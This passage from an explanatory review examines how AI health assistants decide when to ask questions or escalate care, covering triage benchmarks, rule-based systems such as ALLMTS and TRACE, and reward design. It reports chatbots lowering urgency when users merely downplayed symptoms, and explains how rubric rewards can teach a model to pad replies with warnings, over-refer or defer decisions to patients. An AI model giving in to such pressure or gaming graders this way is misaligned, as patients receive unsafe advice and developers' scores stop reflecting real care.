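*CARE-Bench*, a larger test by three of the same researchers, scores asking for more information as a separate action. Hua and colleagues took 500 cases from medical dialogues and patients' questions to doctors, and divided each into up to three stages, with information added at each stage. At every stage, the model had to choose between asking for more information, advising self-care or monitoring, recommending non-urgent care, and recommending urgent care. The researchers tested 11 models on 269 stages and used GPT-5.5 to classify the replies.

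The researchers ran every model with no instructions and again with an instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. Their main score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to each of the four actions. A model loses points both for missing an action and for choosing it wrongly. Scores ranged from 31 to 50 without the instruction and from 47 to 63 with it.

Asking for more information was the weakest of the four. When it was the right action, the models did it only 19.0% of the time without the instruction and 33.5% with it. They recommended non-urgent care in 35% of these decisions without the instruction and 42% with it, so the instruction also made premature referral more common. When urgent care was the right answer, they recommended it about three-quarters of the time with or without the instruction. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which AI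 agents reliably escalated clear emergencies but often recommended a level of care without asking enough clinical questions. How thoroughly the same model questioned patients could also vary greatly from one patient to the next.

The 19.0% can leave out replies that asked questions, because many replies combine advice, warnings and questions, and GPT-5.5 had to choose one label for each. In the smaller study, 8 of 12 first replies without instructions included at least three useful questions, but most also gave advice before the patient could answer. The *CARE-Bench* score therefore reflects how clearly a model puts the question first. Two people checked a sample of 120 classifications and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 95% and 85% of them. The stricter reviewer disagreed mainly about replies that started with questions or had been cut off.

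The models were more accurate once they had all the information. With the instruction, average accuracy was 58% across all stages of the public cases and 74% at the final stage. Some of this improvement arises because asking is the right action less often at the final stage. The models chose the right action at every stage in only 35% of cases.

### Whether models use the answers

An assistant also has to change its advice when it gets an answer. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested this separately by using conversations in which a nurse questions the patient. They used 425 simulated emergency department conversations based on hospital records and 50 written by clinicians. Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated each patient's urgency on a five-level scale at five points. The first rating came after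 the four opening turns, which contain the patient's main complaint, and the last came at the end of the conversation.

The researchers measured how closely the models' ratings agreed with the correct level, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given the complete hospital record, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. In the conversations they scored lower at every point and did not improve significantly in later turns. Removing the opening complaint changed their ratings throughout the conversation, but removing later turns made almost no difference. The models had anchored on the first complaint, meaning that their ratings hardly changed after it.

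In another experiment, the models and three experienced clinicians could decide when they had enough information to give a rating. The clinicians waited longer and scored between 0.89 and 0.94 on 50 simulated conversations. The best model scored 0.295, so the conversations contained useful information that the models did not use.

The models could find that information when asked to look for it. In the clinician-written conversations, Claude and GPT both identified an average of 5.0 red flags per patient at the most urgent level and 0.8 at the least urgent, using only what came after the opening complaint. But in the four models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the probability of the correct level typically fell by a factor of two to six over the course of a simulated conversation. These four models weren't the ones that listed the red flags, so the experiment doesn't show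 a single model finding a flag and then discounting it. But Claude and GPT also failed to improve with more evidence, so it's likely that they discounted flags they could find.

All six models had the full rules of the urgency scale in their instructions, with an order to follow them exactly. Turning on reasoning did not help most of the models either. This is a problem for developers who hope to enforce escalation rules by writing them into a prompt.

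Models can still change their advice for bad reasons. *SIM-UT* (2026) reports that triage chatbots already in use lowered the urgency of their advice when simulated users played down their symptoms without adding new facts. In a Kenyan deployment, the chatbot at first maintained its advice in only 2 of 9 such scenarios, but did so in all 9 after the developers changed the prompts and the software around the model. New prompt rules were necessary but not enough on their own.

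### When questions do harm

Every question gives the user another chance to leave. If 5% of users left at each question (an invented figure), six questions would lose 26% of them, including some with emergencies, before they received any advice. In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a study of a Google research system, 40,000 Fitbit users enrolled but only 13,917 completed a conversation. The paper does not report how many left because of the questions, but an assistant should ask the most important one first.

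The same study is the best evidence that asking is still worthwhile. It randomly assigned users with real symptoms to five versions of the system. One let the user lead the conversation, and the other four interviewed the user before listing possible diagnoses. The interviewing versions were on average 27.6% more accurate, measured by whether the list included the diagnosis the user later reported from a doctor. The researchers told the version with fixed questions to finish within six turns, so an interview doesn't have to be long. But they measured diagnosis, and a system can name the right disease without identifying how urgent it is.

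Leading questions can create false positives. In the earlier example, only 3% of healthy women had headaches that were worst on waking, which gave the symptom a likelihood ratio of 20. If an assistant asks "Is it worse in the morning?", some healthy women who had never thought about it will say yes. If that raises the share of healthy women who say yes to 10%, the likelihood ratio falls to 6. Asking when the headache is worst doesn't suggest an answer. An assistant that goes through a long list of flags with every user will collect many weak positives like these, as the Sydney study of back pain did.

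Sometimes the assistant should give advice before asking questions. If someone reports crushing chest pain and sweating, no likely answer would lower the risk enough to make staying at home safe, so the assistant should tell them to call an ambulance and ask only what would help while they wait. In less clear cases, it can combine one question with a brief precaution. In an example from *CARE-Bench*, a user feels dizzy and asks what to do. The recommended reply asks for the missing facts and adds immediate safety advice, such as not driving. ChatGPT gave the precautions but put its questions at the end, after long lists of warning signs and possible causes.

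Many users also want an answer right away. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people preferred an assistant that showed its answer and its questions in separate columns over one that rarely asked questions. This layout makes the questions harder to overlook, but a patient could still read a reassuring answer and ignore the questions.

### Rules about what to ask

A rule and a probability estimate can both fail when information about a red flag is missing, but in different ways. If the assistant never asked about a flag, software that applies the rule can easily record "no red flags", and some systems do count unmentioned findings as absent. A developer can prevent this by recording each finding as present, absent or not asked, and blocking reassurance while an important one is still "not asked".

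A calibrated estimate would handle the gap better in principle, because it would lower the risk only slightly when the patient says nothing, as in the calculation above, and could identify the question most likely to change the advice. The headache consultations and *CARE-Bench* suggest that current models don't do this reliably. Fixed rules are therefore easier to justify for the questions than for the final decision. It would be absurd to send every vomiting adult to hospital, but requiring the assistant to ask about diabetes whenever an adult reports vomiting adds only one question.

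Fixed questions also don't seem to make interviews worse. In Breda and colleagues' study, versions based on doctors' standard questions were right 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.1% for versions that chose their own. The difference could be due to chance. An assistant could therefore ask a few required questions for each complaint and choose the rest itself.

It is less clear that rules should also determine the advice once the answers are in. The anchoring results favour applying them outside the model, since the models found red flags but did not act on them. But Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* that a triage tool did worse with added rules than when it relied on a prompted model. On 10,030 emergency department cases, the version with rules under-triaged 29.8% of patients, compared with 13.1% for the other, and over-triaged almost as many. Clinicians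 also rated it lower on whether it asked enough questions. It gave the same urgency level every time the researchers repeated a case, even when that level was wrong.

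## Two systems in which the model reads and fixed rules decide

Srirag and colleagues' models could list a patient's red flags, but the flags hardly changed their urgency ratings. One response is to have fixed rules set the rating instead of the model. Clinicians write a set of questions, such as whether the patient has vomited blood, and a rule that assigns a level of care to each pattern of answers. A language model answers the questions from the patient's message, and ordinary software applies the rule. The model's estimate of the risk can then affect the advice only by influencing how it reads the message.

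Two groups published tests of this design in autumn 2026. ALLMTS, from the Polish company Vstorm, runs the protocols that nurses use to advise callers. TRACE, from the non-profit Noora Health, looks for emergencies in WhatsApp messages from families in India. Both did much better than a language model without the rules, but so did a language model given the rules in its prompt.

### ALLMTS and the first "yes"

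Naved and Luo (2024) report in *Contrasting rule and machine learning based digital self triage systems* that 95% of US nurse call centres use the Schmitt-Thompson protocols, and that these have guided more than 200 million consultations. The nurse picks the protocol for the caller's main complaint and asks its questions from most to least urgent, and the first "yes" decides the advice.

*ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) automates this procedure for 314 adult protocols. The system starts from the note a nurse writes during the call and does not talk to the caller itself. The note is typically about 80 words long and covers the complaint, its history, other symptoms and past illnesses.

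The model, GPT-5.2, first extracts the caller's age, sex and main reason for calling. The software keeps the 50 protocols whose titles best match the note, and the model picks one of them. The software accepts only titles on the list, so the model can't invent a protocol.

Each protocol groups its questions by level of care, from calling an ambulance to self-care at home. The model answers every question at every level with "true" or "false". One question is whether the patient is vomiting and the vomit contains red blood or black material like coffee grounds, with an exception for a few red streaks that appeared only once. The model answers each part of this question separately, and the software combines the answers.

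It then recommends the most urgent level with at least one "true" answer. Some questions instead lead to a more suitable protocol, where the process starts again. Answers at less urgent levels cannot lower the recommended level, however many harmless explanations the note contains.

In one test scenario, a 59-year-old woman's left arm suddenly went weak. She dropped a pan and could not move her fingers, but her strength returned within five minutes, and she feels normal when she calls half an hour later. The correct advice is to go to the emergency department now, because brief weakness like this can be a sign of a coming stroke. A model that took her recovery as reassurance, as ChatGPT did when Warren Tierney managed to eat a cookie, would get this wrong. Asking whether the weakness happened would avoid this error, because the answer is the same before and after she recovers.

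Janiszewski and colleagues tested ALLMTS on 566 scenarios with 14 possible levels of care. They compared it with the same model working alone, with the model using web search, and with a version that pasted the selected protocol into the prompt and let the model choose the level itself.

| Method | Correct | Too little care | Too much care |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLMTS | 95% | 4% | 2% |
| Protocol in the prompt | 90% | 5% | 4% |
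| Model with web search | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| Model alone | 47% | 10% | 44% |

(Rounding makes some rows add up to 101%.)

ALLMTS's under-triage rate includes nine scenarios in which the model answered "false" to every question, so the software gave no advice at all.

Some of the unaided model's errors were small, because the 14 levels separate options as close as phoning a doctor now and seeing one within four hours. When the model had to choose between only five broad levels, its accuracy rose to 67% and its over-triage fell to 25%, but ALLMTS scored 96% on the same five levels. Asking the unaided model again would not have helped much. In ten runs on 50 of the scenarios, it chose the wrong broad level every time for 12 of them, while ALLMTS got each one right at least once.

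Most of the improvement came from giving the model the protocol. Pasting it into the prompt raised accuracy by 43 percentage points, and going through the questions one by one added another 5. The model also had an easier task with the protocol in its prompt than without it, because it chose only from the levels that the selected protocol uses.

### What the 95% measures

LaGrange Medical Software, which owns the protocols, also produced the scenarios. A language model drafted them, two nurse editors revised them and a panel of five nurses checked them. Each scenario tests one protocol question, and the correct answer is the level that question leads to. Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation is circular. Vstorm is also LaGrange's software partner.

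The 95% therefore measures how faithfully ALLMTS follows the protocols, not whether patients would be safer. The same applies to the comparison with the nurses, who chose the correct level 94.4% of the time on the 50 scenarios where ALLMTS scored 98%. The unaided model's 44% over-triage rate means it advised more urgent care than the protocol did. Some of that advice may have been sensible, but the test had no real patients whose outcomes could show whether it was.

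ALLMTS also treats as absent any finding that the note does not mention. This does little harm in scenarios written to contain the decisive finding, many of which also list what the patient denies, but it matters more elsewhere. The researchers ran ALLMTS on adult cases from two older collections that were not written for the protocols. Accuracy fell to 41% on the collection by Levine and colleagues and 58% on the one by Semigran and colleagues. Under-triage rose from 4% to 34% and 29%, respectively, although these figures again include cases where ALLMTS gave no advice.

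Clinical experts judged that these cases lacked details needed to apply the protocols, so a nurse would have had to question the patient. But the Oxford trial found that people also leave out details when they type their symptoms into a chatbot. When descriptions are incomplete, the rule that made ALLMTS accurate on its own scenarios produces the more dangerous kind of error. Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version that can record a finding as unknown, then ask about it or pass the case to a nurse.

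### TRACE and its 231 rules

Noora Health trains families in Indian hospitals to care for mothers and newborns, and answers their questions by WhatsApp after they go home. Its nurses receive more than 50,000 medical questions a month and must quickly spot the emergencies among them. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisation first gave a language model a list of danger signs and had it flag emergencies. Staff could find out why the model had made a mistake only by reading its reasoning, one message at a time. Any change to the prompt could also alter its other answers, so each change required a full re-evaluation.

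TRACE replaced that system in June 2026. Families write in seven languages, usually in Roman letters, so a model first translates each message into English. It then extracts symptoms using a vocabulary written by clinicians, which maps 745 ways of describing a problem to 184 standard symptoms. For example, "baby is not moving" and its Hindi equivalent both become "reduced fetal movement". The model also extracts context such as the stage of pregnancy. Software then applies the clinicians' 231 rules to the symptoms, the context and the patient's stored profile, and labels the message as an emergency or not. A nurse sees the label and can override it.

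Of these rules, 141 depend on symptoms alone. A seizure, for example, is always an emergency. The other 90 also require a second symptom or a particular context. Burning urination in pregnancy is an emergency only with fever, and reduced fetal movement only in the second and third trimesters. Clinicians have in effect built the base rate into such rules, as NICE did with its age limits.

TRACE can fail to flag a possible emergency even when its model reads the message correctly. One message, in translation, read "Pregnant woman's blood pressure has increased, BP is 167". The model correctly extracted severe hypertension and recognised that the patient was pregnant. Such a high reading in pregnancy can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication. But the patient was enrolled in the general health programme, and the relevant rule covered only women enrolled as high-risk pregnancies.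 No rule applied, so TRACE did not label the message an emergency.

The record clearly showed that the translation, symptom and context were all correct and that the rule was too narrow. The remedy was for clinicians to extend the rule to all pregnant women. But the example also counts against the design, because the model had extracted the right information and the rules then discarded it. A model that made the decision itself might well have raised the alarm.

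### How many emergencies TRACE catches

Jagga and colleagues compared the systems on 427 real messages; clinicians had labelled 147 of them as emergencies. The table gives each system's sensitivity and PPV for emergencies, with counts calculated from the published rates.

| System | Emergencies caught (of 147) | False alarms (of 280) | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of danger signs | 83 | 44 | 56.5% | 65.4% |
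| Model with the rules in its prompt | 123 | 87 | 83.7% | 58.6% |
| TRACE | 119 | 73 | 81.0% | 62.0% |

TRACE caught 36 more emergencies than the system it replaced but also raised 29 more false alarms. That is clearly an improvement, since a missed emergency does more harm than an unnecessary visit. Compared with the prompt version, TRACE missed four more emergencies and raised 14 fewer false alarms, so it is better only if a miss is less than 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Few people would accept a ratio that low for pregnant women and newborns. However, this difference is small enough to be due to chance, and Jagga and colleagues do not claim that TRACE is more accurate than the prompt version.

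The labels are uncertain as well. Two clinicians labelled all 769 messages and agreed on 83%. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.626. When they disagreed, the senior clinician's label was used. If they disagreed at the same rate on the 427 test messages, the senior clinician alone decided about 70 of those labels, far more than the gap between TRACE and the prompt version. The rules and the labels also come from the same clinical team, so this test is partly circular too. But the messages came from real families and include their omissions and odd phrasing, so the result is more informative than the one for ALLMTS.

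By the time of the paper, TRACE had processed 152,421 messages and flagged 28,535 (18.7%). Nurses marked about 5,000 of the flagged messages (17.8%) as over-escalations, whereas 38% of flagged messages in the test were false alarms. Part of the gap probably comes from the mix of messages. TRACE flagged 26% of the non-emergencies in the test but only 18.7% of all messages in everyday use, which suggests that everyday messages were easier to classify. Busy nurses may also leave some false alarms unmarked. Jagga and colleagues do not treat the nurses' decisions as definitive and are setting up a process to check them.

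There is less evidence about how many emergencies TRACE misses in practice. Nurses did not report more missed emergencies than before, but the previous system had missed 43% of the emergencies in the test. If TRACE improves on that system as much as the test suggests, nurses should have reported far fewer. Noora Health plans a randomised trial of the whole WhatsApp service, which should show whether patients benefit.

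### What separating the steps adds

In both projects, most of the gain came from giving the model detailed rules written by experts. Having fixed rules make the decision instead of the model added 5 percentage points of accuracy for ALLMTS and no measurable accuracy for TRACE. The gain from detailed rules seems to conflict with Srirag and colleagues' finding that models did poorly with the full rules of an urgency scale in their prompts. The reason may be that a general urgency scale leaves much to judgement, while the telephone protocols and Noora's rules name specific findings. Srirag and colleagues' models also had to follow a long conversation rather than read a single note or message.

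The stronger argument for separating the steps is that people can audit the result. A model's explanation of its advice may not be the real reason for it. With ALLMTS or TRACE, people can see from the record exactly which answers produced the advice, but not why the model read the message as it did. At Noora, clinicians correct the vocabulary and the rules themselves, and involve the engineers only when the model has misread something. They added 48 rules in the first few months without changing the prompt. TRACE costs about 50% more per message than putting the rules in the prompt, but at Noora's volume that is only about $17 a month.

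Jagga and colleagues write that clinicians can add rules without causing regressions, meaning new errors in cases that the system used to get right. This is true of the model's reading, which a new rule does not affect, but the rule can still cause false alarms. In one example, TRACE flagged a woman who was still bleeding a month after a caesarean section because the rule covered any prolonged bleeding after birth, and the clinicians had to narrow it. A service that adds a rule after every missed emergency and rarely narrows one will flag more and more healthy people.

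### Misreading, and choosing the wrong protocol

When one "yes" is enough to raise the level of care, small reading errors add up. Suppose a protocol has 20 questions above the correct level, and the model wrongly answers "yes" to 1 in 100 of them. About 18% of callers would then get advice that is too urgent. To keep over-triage at 2%, the model could make this error on only about 1 in 1,000 questions.

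Not every system reads that well. *CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) converted guidelines on headache, back pain and prostate cancer into decision trees and had GPT-4o answer the questions for invented patients. The system missed no one who needed a referral, but it referred about 21 of the 30 headache patients who did not need one. Negation was the main problem. When notes said that a patient "denies neurological deficits", the system tended to refer the patient anyway. With back pain, the model sometimes confused a first episode with pain that had failed to improve over several weeks. TRACE made a related mistake when a pregnant woman asked what to do if there was swelling on her baby's lungs, recording breathing difficulty as her own symptom.

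Staff who answer telephones have similar trouble. In *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description*, Gamst-Jensen, Lippert and Egerod (2017) linked under-triage on a Danish helpline to unusual descriptions of symptoms. A vocabulary like Noora's helps with phrases that clinicians have already seen, but it did not help a woman who wrote that nine months had passed and the date of her operation was behind her. TRACE missed this emergency because its symptoms did not include overdue pregnancy.

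Choosing the wrong protocol can be worse than misreading a single answer, because it makes every later question irrelevant. *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot that guides people through 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. The chatbot handled 99.1% of simulated answers acceptably, but picked the right flowchart from the patient's opening statement only 85% of the time. At those rates, about 80% of six-question conversations would stay on the right path throughout. Many of the wrong choices involved symptoms that occur together, such as chest pain and shortness of breath. The chatbot handles vague replies better than ALLMTS handles gaps, because it repeats or clarifies the question instead of counting an unclear answer as a "no".

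### Over-triage before language models

England's NHS 111 telephone line has long divided the work in the same way, but with a person instead of a model doing the reading. Call handlers without medical training ask questions from a program called NHS Pathways, and its algorithms determine the level of care. In about half of cases a clinician, usually a nurse, then calls back and decides the level of care again. Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, followed 98,946 calls that went through both stages.

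The algorithms rated 71% of these callers as needing care within two hours, while clinicians rated 20% as that urgent. Of the callers the algorithms put in this group, 21% went to an emergency department within a day, compared with 46% of those the clinicians put there. This comparison is biased in the clinicians' favor, because they spoke to the patients last and so influenced who went. The algorithms also caught more of the sickest patients. Among 3,003 people whom hospitals classed as very urgent or worse on arrival, the algorithms had rated 53% as needing care within an hour, and the clinicians 23%.

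The odds of giving low-urgency advice to someone who was then admitted to hospital also varied by a factor of 16 across the middle 95% of clinicians. Fixed rules remove most of this variation, which is one of the better arguments for them.

Fixed rules do not guarantee caution. *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* examined 40,261 NHS 111 callers, 1,200 of whom died or needed organ support within 30 days. The service had advised 310 of them to look after themselves or wait for a non-urgent assessment, though some may have become seriously ill only after the call.

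Symptom checkers, the apps and websites that assess users' symptoms, often run on rules, and their record is similarly mixed. In *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022) tested 22 of them on the 45 cases that Semigran and colleagues used in 2015. Median accuracy was 56%, compared with 59% five years earlier. The apps had become less cautious, and the share of emergencies they missed rose from about 21% to more than 40%. ALLMTS scored 58% on 37 of the same cases, about the same as the typical app, although the apps' testers could add some missing details and ALLMTS had no one to do so.

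Language models have tended to be more cautious than these apps about minor complaints. In *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025) reviewed 19 studies and found that symptom checkers gave the right advice in 42% of cases suited to self-care. Language models, most of them now obsolete, did so in 11%. But the accuracy of individual checkers ranged from 11.5% to 90%. Whether a rule-based system over-triages depends mainly on which findings its designers treat as urgent and how well they maintain the list.

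### A maternity helpline and a general assistant

Noora's service has several features that make fixed rules workable. It covers eight programmes of care and has a record of each patient's programme and often her due date or her baby's age. Its clinicians see enough similar messages to notice what the rules leave out. Nurses also read the messages and can treat one as an emergency even if no rule applies, so the woman with high blood pressure would still have reached a nurse.

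A general assistant usually works without a nurse and often knows nothing about the user beyond the message. It may have to find the health question in a request for help with a letter to an employer. Even 314 protocols would not cover everything people ask, and ALLMTS's are only for adults. Protocols also need regular updates. *Tips for Reviewing and Implementing STCC Annual Telehealth Updates* (Book, Feirer and Maynard, 2026) describes how the owners of the Schmitt-Thompson protocols revise them every year in response to new research and changes in national guidelines. An assistant used worldwide would need such updates for many countries, whose guidelines and health services differ.

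The greatest danger is that the assistant treats the absence of a matching rule as evidence that nothing is wrong. A developer could prevent this by letting rules raise the recommended level of care but never lower it. The assistant would then give the more urgent of the rule's advice and the model's, so a model that recognised severe hypertension in pregnancy could act on it even if no rule matched. But this would bring back nearly all of the model's over-triage. ALLMTS reduced over-triage from 44% to 2% only because the protocol could overrule the model in both directions. Letting a rule make the advice less urgent is safe only where the rules are close to complete and someone has asked the patient the questions they depend on. A maternity helpline can meet those conditions for the problems it sees every day. A general assistant might meet them for a few common complaints, such as a sore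 throat or back pain, but for everything else it depends on the model's own judgement, which developers can try to improve through training.

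## Training a model to escalate

One documented way to train a model to judge when to escalate is to score its replies against experts' criteria and reward the better ones. Another is to write down the principles the model should follow and train it on examples that apply them.

### HealthBench and its emergency cases

OpenAI's best-known set of criteria is *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which contains 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote a rubric for each one, listing criteria worth between −10 and 10 points. A reply about an unconscious neighbour might gain points for telling the user to call an ambulance and lose points for suggesting a drink of water. The language model GPT-4.1 marks which criteria the reply meets, and the score is the total points divided by the maximum possible. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in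 medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other.

Emergency referral is one of HealthBench's seven themes, and physicians sorted its conversations into emergencies, non-emergencies and "conditional" cases, where the right advice depends on something the user has not said. *ClinAlign* (2026), a project that trains models on clinicians' preferences, uses similar categories and describes conditional cases as those in which the model cannot rule out an important risk without key details. In these cases, HealthBench accepts a reply that either asks for the missing facts or explains which circumstances would make the problem an emergency.

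You et al. found 482 conversations in this theme. The physicians had a single majority view on 453 of them: 139 emergencies, 180 conditional cases and 134 non-emergencies. Five models, with reasoning off or kept to a minimum, each correctly labelled between 62% and 86% of the conditional cases. Together, they called a non-emergency an emergency in only 10 of 670 judgments. This is much less over-triage than in most of the tests described earlier, probably because the models could choose a middle category. The result doesn't show what the models would have advised patients, because they were only labelling conversations.

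HealthBench also measures reliability by collecting several replies to the same message, keeping only the lowest score, and averaging these scores across conversations. According to the summary in *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), worst-case performance in the original tests was a third lower than the average. Training a model to maximise its average reward puts little pressure on it to eliminate a rare failure. If it misses 1 emergency in 100 and loses 30 points for each miss, the average loss is only 0.3 points per emergency, and slightly better explanations in other replies could make up for that.

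OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives more recent scores, out of 100:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (1,000 difficult conversations) | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus (criteria that several physicians agreed on) | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional (clinicians' questions) | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

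OpenAI believes the original test is close to its noise ceiling, where differences between the best models mean little, and recommends HealthBench Professional instead. Models have improved most on that test. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians' answers scored 43.7. But HealthBench Professional measures how well models help clinicians, who can recognise a red flag themselves. The system card has no separate score for emergency referral, so it doesn't show whether newer models give patients better advice on when to seek care.

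In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians compared replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model then available to free users, with replies from older models and from other physicians. They found fewer cases in which GPT-5.5 Instant missed a red flag or failed to refer someone. But the announcement gives no rate of unnecessary referrals, and a model can miss fewer red flags simply by referring more people.

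The scores in the table are corrected for length. Longer replies have more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI deducts 2.99 points on HealthBench for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and adds points for shorter replies. Without such a correction, a model trained on rubrics could learn to end every answer with a list of warning signs, because the list would sometimes earn points and rarely lose any.

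### How a score becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to the same message and a grader scores them. Training then makes the higher-scoring replies more likely and the others less likely. Over many thousands of messages, the model learns to produce the kinds of replies that the grader scores highly.

OpenAI used an early version of this for safety training. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues broke the behaviour they wanted into simple statements about a reply, such as "contains a brief apology" or "judges the user". A language model estimated whether each statement was true, and a formula turned these estimates into a reward, which the researchers added to the usual helpfulness reward. They wanted to reduce both unsafe replies and needless refusals, which resemble under-triage and over-triage. On a measure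 that combines the two, the method scored 97.1, against 91.7 for training on human ratings.

The paper also describes how human raters with vague instructions about self-harm favoured replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is no use to people in other countries. A model trained on those ratings would have learned to make referrals without learning their purpose. Written criteria let a developer find and correct this kind of mistake.

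Rubrics extend the method to questions that each need different criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small open model on medical questions this way. On a sample of HealthBench, the model scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on a single overall rating for each reply. The paper did not test different penalties for missed emergencies and false alarms. OpenAI reports in one announcement that it turns its physicians' feedback on more than 700,000 example replies into rubrics for measuring its models, and in another, *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), that it also uses dedicated training for health conversations. Neither announcement explains how that training weighs missed emergencies against false alarms.

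HealthBench divides the points earned in each conversation by the points available, which gives misses and false alarms relative weights that may be unintended. Suppose that sending an emergency patient to hospital earns 10 of the 50 points available in one conversation, so failing to do so lowers the score by 20 percentage points. In another conversation, sending a healthy person to hospital loses 5 points, but only 20 are available, so the score falls by 25 percentage points. The rubrics appear to make a miss twice as bad as a false alarm, but after the division the false alarm lowers the score more. A model rewarded with these scores would escalate only when the probability of an emergency was above 25/45, or 56%.

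A separate rule for critical errors avoids this problem. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) includes a flag for breaches of a critical safety requirement, and good scores elsewhere cannot cancel that flag. In training, the equivalent would be to give no reward to a reply that missed a clear emergency, however well it explained everything else.

Graders can also share the model's mistakes. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models produce answers and then judge them. The models whose judgments matched their own answers more often also repeated more of the clinical mistakes that physicians had identified. The study covered only ten models and did not involve training. But if a model advises that asthma patients who can speak in full sentences are safe at home, a grader that makes the same mistake will reward that advice.

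### What a penalty of 30 to 1 teaches

Suppose a developer deducts 30 points when the model fails to send an emergency patient to hospital, and 1 point when it sends someone who did not need to go. By the threshold formula, a model that learned to maximise this reward would escalate whenever the probability of an emergency was above 1/31, or about 3.2%, even if it was never told the threshold. This is close to England's 3% rule for cancer, which implies nearly the same ratio of penalties.

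The table shows how the best policy changes with the penalty. It assumes 100,000 users, of whom 1,000 have a 50% chance of an emergency, 9,000 have a 5% chance, 40,000 have a 0.2% chance and 50,000 have a 0.01% chance. (These figures are invented.)

| Penalty for a miss | Threshold | Sent to hospital | Emergencies missed | Sent unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 1,000 | 535 | 500 |
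| 30 | 3.2% | 10,000 | 85 | 9,050 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50,000 | 5 | 48,970 |
| 20,000 | 0.005% | 100,000 | 0 | 98,965 |

Raising the penalty from 10 to 30 catches 450 more emergencies, with 19 additional unnecessary trips for each one. Raising it from 30 to 1,000 catches another 80, with about 500 additional unnecessary trips for each. At a penalty of 20,000, the model maximizes its reward by sending everyone to hospital.

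A model that has become too cautious may be hard to correct. Many training methods score a model's replies to a message by comparing them with each other. If every reply tells the user to go to hospital, none can score better for advising an appointment instead, so the training doesn't reduce the excess caution. The developer would have to add examples of calmer advice.

A sensible ratio can have the same effect if the training cases contain too many emergencies. Of the HealthBench conversations that You and colleagues counted, 31% were emergencies. Suppose a developer trains a model on that mix, penalizing a missed emergency 30 times as heavily as a false alarm, and then releases it to users of whom 1% have an emergency. Unless the model learns that emergencies are now rarer, it will overestimate their odds by a factor of about 44. It will escalate users whose real risk is only 0.08%, as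 though the penalty ratio had been about 1,300 to 1. The developer could train on a realistic mix, which would require a great many conversations, or reduce the penalty for a miss to compensate. In this example, the right penalty for a miss would be about 0.7 points, less than the penalty for a false alarm.

The definition of a miss matters just as much. The formula is meant for labels that record whether the patient turned out to have an emergency. Rubrics instead record what physicians thought the patient should do. Physicians send people to hospital for diseases they probably don't have, so their labels already include a threshold that accounts for the harm of a miss. If a developer adds a 30 to 1 penalty, that harm is counted twice, and the model learns to escalate whenever there is a 3% chance that a physician would have done so. With physicians' labels, the penalties should be closer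 to equal. A ratio of 30 to 1 makes sense only with records of what happened to patients, which are much harder to collect.

Lenient grading can also teach a model to overuse conditional advice. Suppose that "go to hospital if it gets worse" loses 10 points when the patient has an emergency and 0.2 points when they don't. It is then the best reply for patients with a risk between 1% and 7.4%, which seems reasonable. But if a lenient grader deducts only 1 point in an emergency, because the reply did mention hospital, conditional advice becomes the best reply for any risk between 0.7% and 44%. The model would learn to leave the decision to the patient in nearly every difficult case. This may partly explain why Fraile Navarro and colleagues found so much conditional advice in free answers, though their study can't show what caused it.

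In the most relevant experiments on unequal penalties, Yamin and colleagues changed the prompt, not the training. Their results show that a model can act on a ratio stated in the prompt, but not that training would give it a stable ratio, or that the ratio would last through a long conversation with a frightened user.

They also suggest a better training goal than any single ratio. The right threshold depends on how full the local hospitals are, as in *IyawoBench v2.0*, so a developer could put a different ratio in each training prompt and calculate the reward from it. The model would then learn to follow the stated ratio, and an operator could change it later without retraining. Yamin and colleagues call for models to follow stated priorities more precisely and mention fine-tuning as one possible way to do this.

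### Written principles

Anthropic relies more openly on judgement. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, the company says it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing rules, because rules fail to anticipate every situation and can do harm when a model follows them rigidly. It also sees advantages in rules: they are predictable and transparent, violations are easy to spot, and they make the model harder to manipulate. It thinks they make most sense when errors would be very serious, when individual judgement may not be reliable enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation.

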